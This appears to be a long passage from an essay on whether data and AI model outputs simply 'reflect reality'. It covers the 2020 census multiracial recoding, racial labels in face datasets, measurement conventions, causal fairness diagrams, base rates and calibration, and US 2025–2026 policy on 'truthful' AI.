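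The sociologists Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that the boom was mostly an illusion. In both years the form had one question about Hispanic origin and another about race. In 2020, for the first time, the bureau also asked people who ticked "white" or "Black" to write in their "origins". A computer program then read up to six origins for each person. If its list placed any of them under a race the person had not ticked, the program added that race.

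The last example in the table comes from Ventura and Flores (2025), in *The “Rise” of Multiracials?*, and the others from Starr and Pao.

| What the person put on the form | Race under the 2010 rules | Race under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked white, with origins in Argentina | White | White and some other race |
| Ticked white, with origins in South Africa | White | White and Black |
| Ticked Black, with origins in the Dominican Republic | Black | Black and some other race |
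| Ticked Korean, and wrote "Costa Rican" under "some other race" | Asian | Asian and some other race |

Both sets of rules changed some people's answers. The 2020 rules assigned the first three people a race they had not ticked, and the 2010 rules discarded part of the fourth person's answer.

Starr and Pao cite age patterns as evidence that the rules caused much of the increase. More children now have parents of different races, so real growth should be fastest among the young, as it was between 2000 and 2010. Yet from 2010 to 2020 the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by much less among the young. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few older people were counted as multiracial in 2010, and the same increase is a larger percentage of a smaller starting number. In percentage points, the rise was greater among children (from 5.6% to 15.1%)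 than among adults (from 2.1% to 8.8%). Still, it would be strange if so many older people had suddenly begun to think of themselves as multiracial.

Comparing two years close together is more convincing, because the population can hardly have changed between them. The bureau's annual American Community Survey put the multiracial share at 3.4% in 2019, before the bureau adopted the new coding for it. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of Hispanic people classed as white alone fell by about two thirds, and the number classed as white and some other race rose about eightfold.

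Ventura and Flores also checked the Current Population Survey, which had kept its questions the same and barely changed its processing. If Americans had begun to see themselves differently, the change should have shown up there too. In the American Community Survey, after allowing for factors such as age and income, the odds that a Hispanic person was counted as multiracial were 15.7 times as high in 2021 as in 2010. In the Current Population Survey, the ratio was 1.0, meaning no change. When Ventura and Flores recoded the newer American Community Survey answers to follow the 2010 rules as closely as they could, its ratio fell from 15.7 to 0.8.

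Ventura and Flores estimate that the new processing doubled the multiracial share of the whole population. If it also doubled the census figure, the old rules would have given about 17 million multiracial people in 2020. That is nearly 90% more than in 2010, so some of the growth was probably real, and they also find that younger generations are more multiracial than older ones. But their correction covered only Hispanic respondents, and the program also recoded others, such as white people who listed Cherokee among their origins. The real growth may therefore have been smaller. Nobody outside the Census Bureau can settle this, because the bureau has not released the full answers. According to Schneider (2025), in *U.S. multiracial boom was mostly an illusion*, researchers had been asking the bureau since 2021 to rerun the 2020 answers under the 2010 rules, but by January 2025 it had not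 done so.

The bureau itself had attributed the differences largely to its new questions and processing, and advised caution in comparing the two years. It considers the new method more accurate because people's detailed answers give a fuller picture of how they identify. Starr and Pao reply that people do not necessarily identify with the origins they list. Someone may list a distant ancestor found through a DNA test, and most South Africans who have moved to the United States are white. In 1994 the bureau had described its racial data as showing how people classify themselves. If it still wants to measure that, the box a person ticked is better evidence than a program's inference from a country's name. The written origins are useful if the bureau now wants to measure ancestry, but a country is a poor guide to race.

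William Frey, a demographer at the Brookings Institution, told Schneider that the change was not "that big of a deal" for most people who use the data, but it could matter a good deal for some. A forecaster who projected the growth rate of the 2010s forward would predict 127 million multiracial Americans in 2030. Since 2000, federal agencies enforcing civil rights law have counted people who are white and one minority race as members of that minority. Starr and Pao point out that if Elon Musk had ticked "white" and written "South Africa", he would have counted as Black.

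### Racial labels in photographs

People at least begin by describing themselves on a census form, but the racial labels in photograph collections used to train and test computer vision usually depend on how a face looks to somebody else. To examine how consistent these labels are, Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a classifier on each of several collections to learn how that collection applied its labels, then compared the labels the classifiers gave to the same faces. The collections used similar names for racial categories but applied them in substantially different ways, and some categories were less consistent than others.

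Totals can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose two classifiers each label 250 of 1,000 faces as white, but only 150 faces are in both groups. Both classifiers would put the collection at 25% white, although they label 200 people differently. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also relied on a classifier to measure how often a program gave a blurred face the wrong race. Another classifier might have given different error rates, though it seems unlikely to have reversed a difference as large as the one between 33% and 68%.

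### Agreeing on a category before counting it

The French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières held that to quantify something, people must agree on a convention and then measure. To count the unemployed, for instance, somebody has to decide whether to include people who have given up looking for work. Desrosières thought the word "measurement" hides this first step because it suggests that the thing already existed in a measurable form. He did not conclude that statistics are fictions, since people can rely on the figures and plan around them once many institutions have used a convention for years.

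The conventions for classifying race have changed often. The history in Benthall and Haynes's paper implies that an American with one Black grandparent would have counted as "mulatto" in the 1880 census, "quadroon" in 1890, "Negro" in 1900, "mulatto" again in 1910 and "Negro" in 1930. A model trained on these records would reflect large rises and falls in the number of "mulattos" that were not caused by births, deaths or migration.

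A classification can also change the people it describes, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. People may learn how others classify them and then act or see themselves differently, whereas quarks behave the same way whatever physicists call them. Experts may then have to revise the category to fit the changed people, which completes the loop. One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality, a diagnosis whose typical symptoms changed as patients and doctors learned what to expect.

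The category "Hispanic" may have had a similar effect. Ventura and Flores write that in the 1960s, Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans in the United States did not necessarily think of themselves as one group. Activists wanted the census to identify Hispanics as a minority, and when the 1980 census asked everyone whether they were Hispanic, a media campaign promoted the idea of a single Hispanic group. In 2020 the census counted 62.1 million Hispanic or Latino people. Immigration and births explain much of that number, but the count also depended on the census offering the category, and choosing it may have encouraged some people to see themselves as Hispanic.

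Looping is different from a change in how people answer a question. In 2010 the Mexican census slightly changed its wording about ethnic identity, and the number of people identifying as Indigenous more than doubled. Few of them can have changed much between censuses. Comparing the results with a survey that keeps its method can help separate the two explanations, because a real change in how people see themselves should appear in both. The American multiracial boom failed this test, but it could still produce some looping later if people who read that one American in ten is multiracial become more willing to call themselves that.

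Looping makes social categories harder to study, but researchers can still count them at a given time, just as they can correctly measure a harbour's depth at noon even though the tide changes it all day.

### Concepts with no single defining property

Poverty is hard to measure because the word covers many things that don't always occur together, such as low income, debt, bad housing and poor health. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Cartwright and Bradburn (2011) call such a concept a *Ballung*, a term from the Austrian sociologist Otto Neurath. It comes from the German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. Members of a Ballung category resemble one another in various ways, as relatives do, but may not all share any one feature.

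To measure poverty precisely, researchers have to replace the everyday concept with a narrower one, and they have many to choose from. For example, two villages might each have 26 people in ten households, six with one person and four with five. In the first village, three of the one-person households are poor. In the second, two of the five-person households are poor. The first village has more poverty if researchers count households (30% against 20%), but the second has more if they count people (38% against 12%).

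Researchers also choose how to define the poverty line. If everybody's income doubles while prices stay the same, fewer people will fall below a line set at a fixed sum, but just as many will fall below one set at half the typical income. Both results are correct, but somebody who reads only that "poverty fell" or "poverty did not change" will not know which definition the researcher used.

Cartwright and Bradburn suggest that a table of indicators or an index usually suits these concepts better than a single scale. Their example is a European measure of social exclusion with three levels. The first covers seven or eight leading factors, including inequality and poverty, the second adds a much longer list for completeness, and the third lets each country include factors that matter in its own way of life. This approach keeps more of the original meaning, but a long table is hard to take in,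 and results from different studies are hard to combine when their measures were designed for one purpose or country.

A concept created by society can still be precise. Being a stepmother depends entirely on social relations, yet it is usually clear who is one. Some governments have defined race in minute detail, so that officials could apply the labels without hesitation, even though the features they used had no other importance. A category can also have a loose boundary without being imaginary. Botanists, for example, group plants by real, overlapping resemblances.

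Choosing the wrong concept can make a model's labels misleading even when they are recorded correctly. In *Theory In, Theory Out*, Radford and Joseph (2020) discuss researchers who want to infer people's politics from their tweets. A researcher might label anyone who supports public health care a liberal, and assume that liberals are Democrats. But Donald Trump praised public health care in his campaign and was still the Republican candidate. Radford and Joseph argue that party membership depends more on which side people identify with than on their policy views, so someone predicting party should look at whose side people take. The researcher could not have learned this from extra data without some theory of what a party is.

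Well-being is further complicated because any definition of it says what is good for people. If parents of young children enjoy their days less than other adults do but find their lives more meaningful, then whether having children raises well-being depends on whether well-being means enjoyment or meaning. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements such as "having children raises well-being" *mixed claims*. They are empirical, because researchers need data to test them, but at least one of their terms contains a value judgement. That judgement is part of what the claim means, whereas in inductive risk, values affect how much evidence a scientist requires.

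Alexandrova thinks mixed claims can still be objective if researchers take certain steps. They should openly state the value judgements in their definitions, since these can easily go unnoticed. They should then check whether the result would survive a different judgement. If losing a job lowered both enjoyment and meaning, for instance, researchers could conclude that it lowers well-being without settling which one matters. Where the judgement does affect the result, they should consult the people concerned, including those affected by any policy based on the result, rather than impose their own view.

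The check for agreement between definitions is the most useful of these because anyone can repeat it. Consultation is less reliable because the people consulted may disagree or may have adjusted their expectations to bad circumstances. It can make a definition more legitimate without making it correct. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reporting only that parents scored lower on a certain enjoyment questionnaire, but a minister can't judge from that alone whether a policy is good for families.

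### Facts that exist by agreement

Categories that people have made up can still support objective claims. A banknote is money only because people accept it as money, and citizenship exists only because states recognise it. Yet there are facts about how much money is in someone's account, and a person can be wrong about being a citizen. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle explains this by separating two meanings of "objective". Money, unlike a mountain, depends on human attitudes for its existence. But a statement about someone's bank balance, like one about a mountain's height, can be true or false whatever the speaker thinks of it.

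Race has sometimes been a category defined by law. US law once allowed only "free white persons" among immigrants to become citizens, so courts had to decide who was white. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, on the grounds that he was Caucasian but not white. The reasoning was inconsistent, but the ruling settled whether Thind was legally white, and therefore whether he could be a citizen. A record of his legal race could be accurate even though the law behind it was unjust.

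The comparison with money works less well where no institution has the authority to settle disputes. If two people disagree about a bank balance, the bank's records will normally settle it. But a man may think of himself as white, look Hispanic to his neighbours and have a Cherokee great-grandmother. No procedure outside a particular form or law would establish which of these determines his race. How he identifies, how others see him and who his ancestors were are separate facts, and errors arise when someone calls all of them his race and treats a record of one as a record of the others.

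Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that a person has no true probability of reoffending or defaulting for a model to discover. They think any such probability depends on a population that somebody has chosen. To show how much the choice can matter, they predicted people's 2018 incomes from US survey data, training one model on records from 2017 alone and another on records from 2014 to 2017. In the four largest states the two models were about equally accurate, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for around 10% of people.

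Either period is a reasonable choice, since the longer one contains more data and the shorter one is more recent, and this supports their argument. They also imagine three loan applicants with very high incomes and otherwise excellent records, two of whom happened to default. Few people would say that the true risk for anyone with that profile is two thirds, even if these three were the only people in the country who had it.

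Höltgen and Williamson conclude that machine learning models are far from objective because they depend on so many design choices. This seems right for claims about a single person's "real" risk, but a claim about a named group can still be true or false. If 1,000 defendants released in one county during one year had a score of seven, the number of them who faced a new charge within two years is a matter of fact. A court can check a tool against that number, provided nobody describes the number as an inherent property of each defendant.

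### What a "sex" or "race" variable stands for

Many researchers who test for discrimination use causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men or slightly better. They had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

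The usual diagram has an arrow from sex to department, another from department to admission and a third straight from sex to admission. If S is an applicant's sex, D the department and A the admission decision, this gives two equations:

D = f(S), and A = g(S, D)

A researcher finds the direct effect of sex by holding the department fixed and changing only the sex, comparing g(female, history) with g(male, history). The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this method, suggests treating this effect as deliberate discrimination. At Berkeley, the effect was close to zero. The calculation depends on modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism, so that a researcher could change one without disturbing the others.

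Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that modularity requires a strange idea of sex. The diagram treats sex as a trait inside a person, like having size 8 feet, that causes things outside the person, such as an interest in history. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. A chess queen offers a rough comparison. Its moves are not an effect of its shape, and a piece of the same shape that could move only one square would not be a queen. Similarly, if nobody had expectations about which subjects suit women, being a woman would mean something different. On this view, a researcher who "adjusts for department" removes part of sex instead of isolating it.

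Defenders of causal methods reasonably answer that an experiment only has to change what the decision-maker sees, not anybody's sex. A researcher can send the same application under a female name and a male name, much as Guilbeault and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write résumés under different names. The effect of the name is a well-defined causal quantity, whatever sex turns out to be, and a large effect is strong evidence that the decision-maker treats women and men differently.

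Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of such experiments contain the same mistake as the diagrams. The experiment finds the effect of a name, and calling this sex discrimination rather than a dislike of certain names requires some understanding of what the name signals. That is true, but people usually have that understanding, so the experiment remains useful. Their argument is stronger for the indirect route. If schools had steered girls away from well-funded subjects, deciding whether a gap that ran through departments was innocent would be a question of fairness, not statistics. The equations can show how large the gap is along each route but not which routes should count.

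Benthall and Haynes make a related argument about race, which they describe as a political status that other people assign and that has marked who receives privileges. In their view, racial statistics "do not reflect a stable 'ground truth'", so a developer who treats race as one more column of personal data misunderstands it. Facebook, for example, once let advertisers choose or exclude users by "ethnic affinity", which it worked out from the pages and posts they engaged with. The company said this was not race, and it had never asked users for their race, but advertisers could still use the category to keep housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian users.

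A system that ignores race will tend to reproduce existing inequalities, and nobody will be able to measure them, but a system that uses racial labels helps to keep those labels in use. Benthall and Haynes propose instead that a program look for groups of people who live apart or belong to separate social networks, without using racial labels. Developers would then apply fairness adjustments to those groups.

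But the program's groups would also depend on choices, such as how many groups to look for and whether to give more weight to neighbourhoods or friendships. They could also miss the people who most need protection. If a landlord turns away a Black family that has always lived and worked among white people, the program would probably group the family with its white neighbours, so the refusal would not show up as a difference between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score only because the hospital had recorded race. American racial categories have changed a great deal over a century, but a comparison of patients over three years only needs the categories to stay stable for that period.

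### What a definition settles and what it leaves open

Once people have fixed a definition, a count can be right or wrong. The 2020 census missed some Black and Hispanic residents and some American Indians on reservations, which was an error under any definition of race in use. If the rule is that anyone who ticks "white" and lists Argentina belongs to two races, there is a correct number of such people, and two careful clerks with the same forms should agree on it. In this sense a figure of 33.8 million could be objective, and so could a figure of 17 million under other rules.

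Evidence can also help people choose between definitions, as long as they know what they want the category for. A study of whether landlords discriminate needs data on how applicants look or sound to landlords, since landlords never see the census form. A study of how immigrants' grandchildren come to see themselves needs the grandchildren's own answers. Research on an inherited disease needs data on ancestry that is more detailed than "white" or "Asian". A label that works well for one purpose may be useless for another, and researchers can test this by checking how often the different kinds of record differ for the same person.

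Counting cannot determine which purpose an official statistic should serve, and the choice can have large effects. In 2024 the US government adopted a single combined question for race and ethnicity. When the Census Bureau tested such a question in 2015, about 70% of Hispanic respondents chose "Hispanic" alone. Only 19% identified as white and no other race, compared with about half when race and ethnicity were separate questions.

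In September 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed new limits on demographic questions, and the next census may not ask about race at all. The proposal describes race as one of the "immaterial personal characteristics" that should not distort a count of residents. That description may be fair if the count is used only to divide seats in Congress between the states, which depends on how many people live in each, but race is material to finding out whether a state has drawn its districts to weaken Black voters.

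Contreras (2026) explains in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Census Bureau could still take people's race from existing government records and ask about it in other surveys. Civil rights groups object that officials would then decide people's race instead of letting them identify it themselves. Of 52,424 public comments published by mid-October, 86% opposed the proposal, though commenters are not a representative sample. The bureau has not explained whether its records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, a woman who calls herself Black but is listed as white in her file would be counted as white, and checking the count against the files would show no error.

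## What follows when the pattern in the data is true?

Suppose the records are sound, the label measures the right thing and training adds no distortion. The defence then rests on its remaining premise, that a true report is no less objective for being unwelcome. Miessler imagines that you tell an AI you voted for Trump and did not go to college, and it recommends a gun shop or a way to make money in a tough economy. He would not call this bias, though you might find it rude.

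The premise is right about the pattern itself. The recommendation goes further, because it is a guess about one person, who may dislike guns and have plenty of money. People use true group differences in at least four ways, and only one of them simply repeats the pattern. For example, suppose a region has 1,000 engineers, of whom 150 are women:

| Use | Claim | What must be true besides the count |
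|---|---|---|
| Describing the present | 15% of the region's engineers are women | Nothing |
| Forecasting the next case | The next engineer to join a project has a 15% chance of being a woman | The project draws on these engineers without favouring either sex |
| Explaining a cause | Few engineers are women because few women are suited to the work | Aptitude produces the gap, rather than schooling, hiring or working hours |
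| Judging a person | This woman is unlikely to be a good engineer | Women in her position do the job badly, and nothing known about her outweighs that |

It remains true that 15% of engineers are women even if employers broke the law to keep women out. But it does not follow that a particular woman is less likely to be a good engineer. Suppose there are 850 male engineers and 150 female engineers, and 80% of each group do the job well. Then 680 men and 120 women are good engineers, so women make up 15% of the good engineers. But a woman in this group has an 80% chance of being a good engineer, the same as a man. A recruiter who marked her down because of the 15% would be mistaking women's share of the good engineers for her chance of being one.

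### Assumed objectivity

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1987 that if people look neutrally at an unequal society, they stop seeing the harm in it, and it "becomes just the way things are". The philosopher Sally Haslanger made this more exact in a chapter that first appeared in 1993, *On Being Objective and Being Objectified*. She describes a way of reasoning that she calls assumed objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* lists its four rules, which come to this:

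1. Treat a genuine regularity in how something behaves as a result of its nature.
2. Make decisions that fit the natures of things.
3. Count a regularity as genuine if the circumstances are normal, your social position does not affect what you observe, and you have not influenced the things you are observing.
4. Assume that every regularity you observe meets these conditions.

Without the last rule, this is a sensible way to look after plants. Närvänen (2020), in *A Non-Moral Critique of the Norm of Assumed Objectivity*, retells Haslanger's example of begonias, which die when watered with ammonia, whoever waters them and wherever they grow. A gardener can reasonably conclude that begonias can't tolerate ammonia and stop using it.

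The last rule lets people skip the checking. Närvänen imagines maths teachers who notice that boys at their school do better in tests than girls. They assume the circumstances are normal, attribute the difference to the boys' inherent abilities, and decide that training girls in maths is a waste of time. The girls will then probably keep scoring lower. Similarly, careers advisers who took the 15% as a sign of what women are like could steer girls away from engineering and so help keep the figure at 15%, much as a prediction can affect the records later used to confirm it.

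Haslanger objects to assumed objectivity because it helps to preserve inequality and produces false beliefs about people's natures. Rae Langton, another philosopher, thinks it also produces true beliefs that are unjustified. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, but if powerful people force others to behave as they expect, the world has changed to fit the belief. Evangelia Papadaki replies that once people have been made to behave in a certain way, anyone can observe that behaviour, and the rules of reasoning are not to blame for how it came about.

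Papadaki seems right about the bare generalisation. Someone who counts 150 women among 1,000 engineers has good grounds for believing the figure, whatever caused it. Närvänen accepts that Langton's argument fails but finds a different fault in assumed objectivity. "Women don't become engineers" can mean that they normally don't or that they don't by nature, and assumed objectivity leads people to the second belief. Even if that belief were true, people who reached it this way would not know it, because they would have believed it even if it were false.

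Middlebury College's course notes on the chapter raise a different objection, that assumed objectivity is too strong to be a norm of rationality because most rational people recognise that some correlations are spurious. This objection is fair if the rules are meant to describe careful science, but they are more convincing as a description of a common shortcut. A defender could also correctly point out that a fitted model contains no theory about anyone's nature, and that its forecasts only require the pattern to continue. So the people who read the output are usually the ones who make the mistake.

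The wording of an output can encourage that mistake. In *The Normal, the Natural and the Good*, Haslanger (2014) discusses sentences that generalise without giving a number, such as "boys don't cry". This could be a report of what most boys do, a claim about what boys are like, or an instruction to boys. Because the same words can have all three meanings, people can move from believing that things tend to be a certain way to believing that they should be that way. In Haslanger's counterexample, if toxins in the environment deformed most newborns, deformity would be statistically normal, but nobody would think pregnancies ought to go that way.

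Such sentences also don't reliably show how common something is. Haslanger quotes the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's observation that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although more than 80% are. A chatbot that turned "85% of these engineers are men" into "engineers are men" would drop the number and leave readers to supply a reason. Word vectors that put "engineer" close to male words are similarly ambiguous.

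### Accurate figures that do not carry over

A statistic can also mislead people who draw no conclusions about anyone's nature. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is whether it applies to unobserved cases. In Munton's account, a person who believes a statistic also makes an unstated assumption about the circumstances in which it holds, and that assumption can be wrong even if the statistic is accurate.

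Suppose 60% of the cars on a ferry one morning are Volvos because a Volvo owners' club is on board. A deckhand could count them correctly but would be wrong to expect 60% again tomorrow, when the club may not be there. Munton thinks beliefs about groups of people can have the same flaw, which would help explain why people find such beliefs troubling even when the figures are accurate.

To see how this works with the engineers, suppose researchers follow all 1,000 for five years:

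| Group | Engineers at the start | Still engineers after five years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Women | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| People at firms with flexible hours | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Women at firms with flexible hours | 50 | 45 | 90% |

It is true that 60% of the women stayed, but a manager at a firm with flexible hours who expected 60% of its women to stay would be badly wrong. The figure depends on where women happen to work. If another 50 women had worked at firms with flexible hours and stayed at the same rate as the women already there, the figure would have been 75%.

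The table does not show that flexible hours made people stay, since women who were already determined to stay may have looked for firms that offered them. Finding out would take something like a trial in which some firms introduced flexible hours and others did not. An employer deciding whether to change the hours needs to know the cause, though a forecaster does not as long as nothing changes.

A defender could say that the fault lies in how the manager used the figure. Munton places it in the belief itself, because she thinks that what a person believes about a statistic includes an unstated assumption about where it holds. On either view, developers must say which people and conditions an estimate covers, because "60% of women stay" is incomplete without them.

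Munton (2023) has since made the bolder claim, in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, that matching beliefs closely to the evidence can help people know how things are while making it harder for them to learn how things could be. The abstract of a talk on the same theme, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge* (2021), applies this to limits on gender stereotypes and to the representation of minorities in children's books. If a child's books showed 20 engineers in the example's proportions, three would be women. Books that showed ten women would misrepresent the workforce but might teach the child sooner that women can do the job.

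The argument assumes that people learn what is possible from what they experience. This is plausible for young children, but an adult can be told that the share is 15% and that it could be different. The argument gives no reason to print a false figure in a labour report.

### One person, several base rates

Suppose Ana, an engineer at a firm with flexible hours, asks how likely she is to still be an engineer in five years. The figure is 80% for engineers, 60% for women and 90% for people who work flexible hours. All three figures are correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949: "An individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes".

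Choosing the narrowest group, which here gives 90%, doesn't settle the matter, because that group can be narrowed further. Suppose four of the 50 women in it are over 55, as Ana is, and two of the four stayed. Her figure is now 50%, based on four people. If Ana keeps adding facts about herself, she will end up in a group of one, with no past cases to count. She could stop at the narrowest group large enough to give a stable figure, but several groups may qualify, as they did for the 50-year-old defendant with many arrests.

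*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) applies the problem to a common defence of risk scores. A score is calibrated if, for instance, 60% of the people who receive a score of 60% reoffend. Many writers hold that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Northpointe's claim that COMPAS predicted equally well for Black and white defendants is appealing for a similar reason.

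Suppose an algorithm gives each of 100 defendants a 60% risk of reoffending. Half are Black and half are white, and 30 people in each half reoffend, so the score is calibrated by race. But 40 of the 100 are under 25, and 32 of these reoffend, compared with 28 of the 60 older defendants. The same score therefore corresponds to a reoffending rate of 80% for the young and 47% for the rest. A judge who sees a young Black defendant with this score has no obvious reason to use the 60% rate for Black defendants rather than the 80% rate for young ones.

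The developers could add age to the model, but the same problem would then arise with another grouping. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one could define a group of only the people it gets wrong. Some of these groups would be absurd, and nobody would expect a court to check them all. Calibration by race is still useful evidence that a tool does not systematically overstate the risk for one race, but it does not establish what a score means for a particular person.

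### Whether a person has a true probability

The reference class problem is one reason why Höltgen and Williamson deny that a person has a true probability for a model to discover. They criticise a claim by Austria's public employment service about a model it developed to help allocate job-training places. The service said that the model's predictions aimed for "the highest objectivity possible" by following "the real chances on the labour market". If nobody has a real chance of this kind, the service cannot justify the model by how closely it follows such chances, and would have to defend its choices of data and categories directly.

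This argument may seem to go too far, because the chance of rolling a six looks like a plain fact about a die. Höltgen and Williamson answer that such figures look objective because they barely change when someone learns more about the situation. Even in gambling, this stability has limits. Höltgen (2026) recounts in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that improved on the usual odds for roulette and used it successfully in casinos. A forecast of Ana's career is much less stable, because almost every new fact about her changes it.

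Höltgen and Williamson also answer the objection that models could hardly work if there were no true probabilities behind the data. Their mathematical result needs only a finite set of records. Suppose a rule makes mistakes about 200 of 1,000 people, and someone draws 500 of them. In about 95% of the possible draws, the rule's error rate among those 500 is between 17.5% and 22.5%, so it is also close to 20% among the other 500. This follows from counting the possible draws, without any assumption about hidden chances. They prove a similar result for a model chosen from a family of rules, provided the family is not too flexible for the number of records.

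Against this scepticism, *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) holds that probability is objective because certain systems produce objective frequencies. That is a reasonable account of dice, which people can roll thousands of times in the same conditions, but Ana will have only one career. Even if she has a true probability, the records give 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and do not show which is closest to it.

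Höltgen does not think this makes probabilities useless. He judges them in sets, by whether the predictions add up to the number of events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Here each p is a prediction, and each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an insurer gives each of 1,000 customers a 5% chance of making a claim and 50 of them claim, the two sides match. The insurer can then set its prices without knowing which 50 customers will claim, as long as the claims cost about the same. If the 50 claimants all had expensive cars, the insurer would need its predictions to add up correctly for expensive and cheap cars separately.

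A patient is in a different position because she gets only one outcome. Doctors told the actor Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to regard it as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on how the doctors had classified her. But he admits that someone who makes only a few grave decisions cannot count on predictions and outcomes balancing out, and suggests that it may be sensible for them to be more cautious.

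### The defender's reply

A defender can accept all of this and answer that nobody could live without relying on group patterns. A doctor who ignored the mutation because it was only a fact about a group would make worse predictions. Suppose 1,000 women have it and 870 will develop cancer. If the doctor gave each of them the general figure of 12%, he would expect only 120 cases. Ignoring a difference between the sexes led doctors to prescribe many women too high a dose of the sleeping pill Ambien.

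Everyday reasoning also relies on generalisations about groups. Martin (2016), in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, grants that stereotypes are linked to prejudice but argues that it can be rational to apply them when they are generally true. Höltgen and Williamson do not object in principle to using data from other people to make decisions about someone, since human judgement relies on such data too.

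The reply works against a total ban on group statistics, but it is weaker as a defence of everything people do with them. Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, one of the first Black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington. In 1995, on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a party there, and a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. If 19 of every 20 Black men in the building had worked there, her guess would have had a 95% chance of being right, but she could still have avoided the mistake by asking.

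The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* distinguishes thinking that something is likely from acting as though one knew it. Its example is a judge who assumed that Bryan Stevenson, a Black lawyer, was the defendant. Stevenson says the harm comes from such presumptions accumulating. If 20 guests a year relied on the 95% figure, the same few Black members would bear all the mistakes, which an average error rate of 5% would not show.

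Philosophers disagree about what kind of fault this is. Babic and Johnson King (2019) report in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* that some think morality forbids such inferences even when the evidence requires them, which leaves people with a tragic conflict. Others answer that the evidence sometimes does not support the inference. In the Cosmos Club case, both sides could agree that the woman should have asked.

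### Disagreements that more evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are factual. Researchers can find out whether more women stay in engineering when firms change their hours, whether a figure from one group of firms holds in another, and whether women with the same training do the job as well as men. If women's nature explains the 15%, the share should change little when schools and employers treat women differently, and researchers can test that too.

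Suppose careful research showed that 60% of women and 80% of men would stay at a particular firm for five years, and that the firm could find no better way to predict who would leave. The research would not settle the moral question of whether the firm may turn Ana away because of what other women have done. That question is harder still if the women left because the firm gave them worse projects, since the firm would be using the effects of its own conduct as a reason not to hire her.

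Insurance mixes the two kinds of question. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an ideal in which each customer's premium equals their expected claims. Insurers can calculate expected claims only by grouping customers, and a man's risk will differ depending on whether it is calculated from his age or his sex.

Suppose an insurer has 100 male drivers who cost it an average of £600 a year and 100 female drivers who cost £400. It can charge each sex its own average or charge everybody £500, and either way it collects £100,000. Whether women would leave for a cheaper rival at £500 is a factual question, and so is whether the men cost more because they drive further. If they do, the insurer could charge by distance, and a man who seldom drives would no longer pay for other men's mileage. If the gap remains among men and women who drive the same distance, people who agree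 on every figure can still disagree about whether a careful man should pay £200 more than a careful woman.

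## Does correcting a model for group differences make it less accurate?

An insurer that charges men and women the same price, although its records show that men cost more to insure, chooses not to use a pattern in its data. Developers can make a similar choice with a model, for instance by requiring it to approve equal shares of two groups. People often assume that such a correction makes the model fairer but less accurate. Since 2025 the US government has relied on a similar assumption and has begun to treat some corrections as departures from the truth.

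### The executive orders on "truthful" AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order bars federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Its two principles are that large language models should be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking means prioritizing accuracy and objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025 the White House budget office sent agencies memo M-26-04 on applying these principles when they buy AI.

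These rules apply to the government's own purchases and do not cover risk scores such as COMPAS. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, has a wider aim. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". He cited Colorado's AI law as an example, saying it could "force AI models to produce false results".

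The phrase "truthful outputs" restates the "data reflects reality" defence in legal language. It assumes that an output is true until someone alters it. The health-cost software is a counterexample, because it understated Black patients' needs before anyone corrected it.

### How an accurate-looking product could deceive

The FTC carried out Trump's instruction on July 1, 2026, when its commissioners voted 2–0 to release the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal, with a comment period that had closed on July 31. A final version would tell companies how the FTC means to apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, its existing ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but would not create new legal duties.

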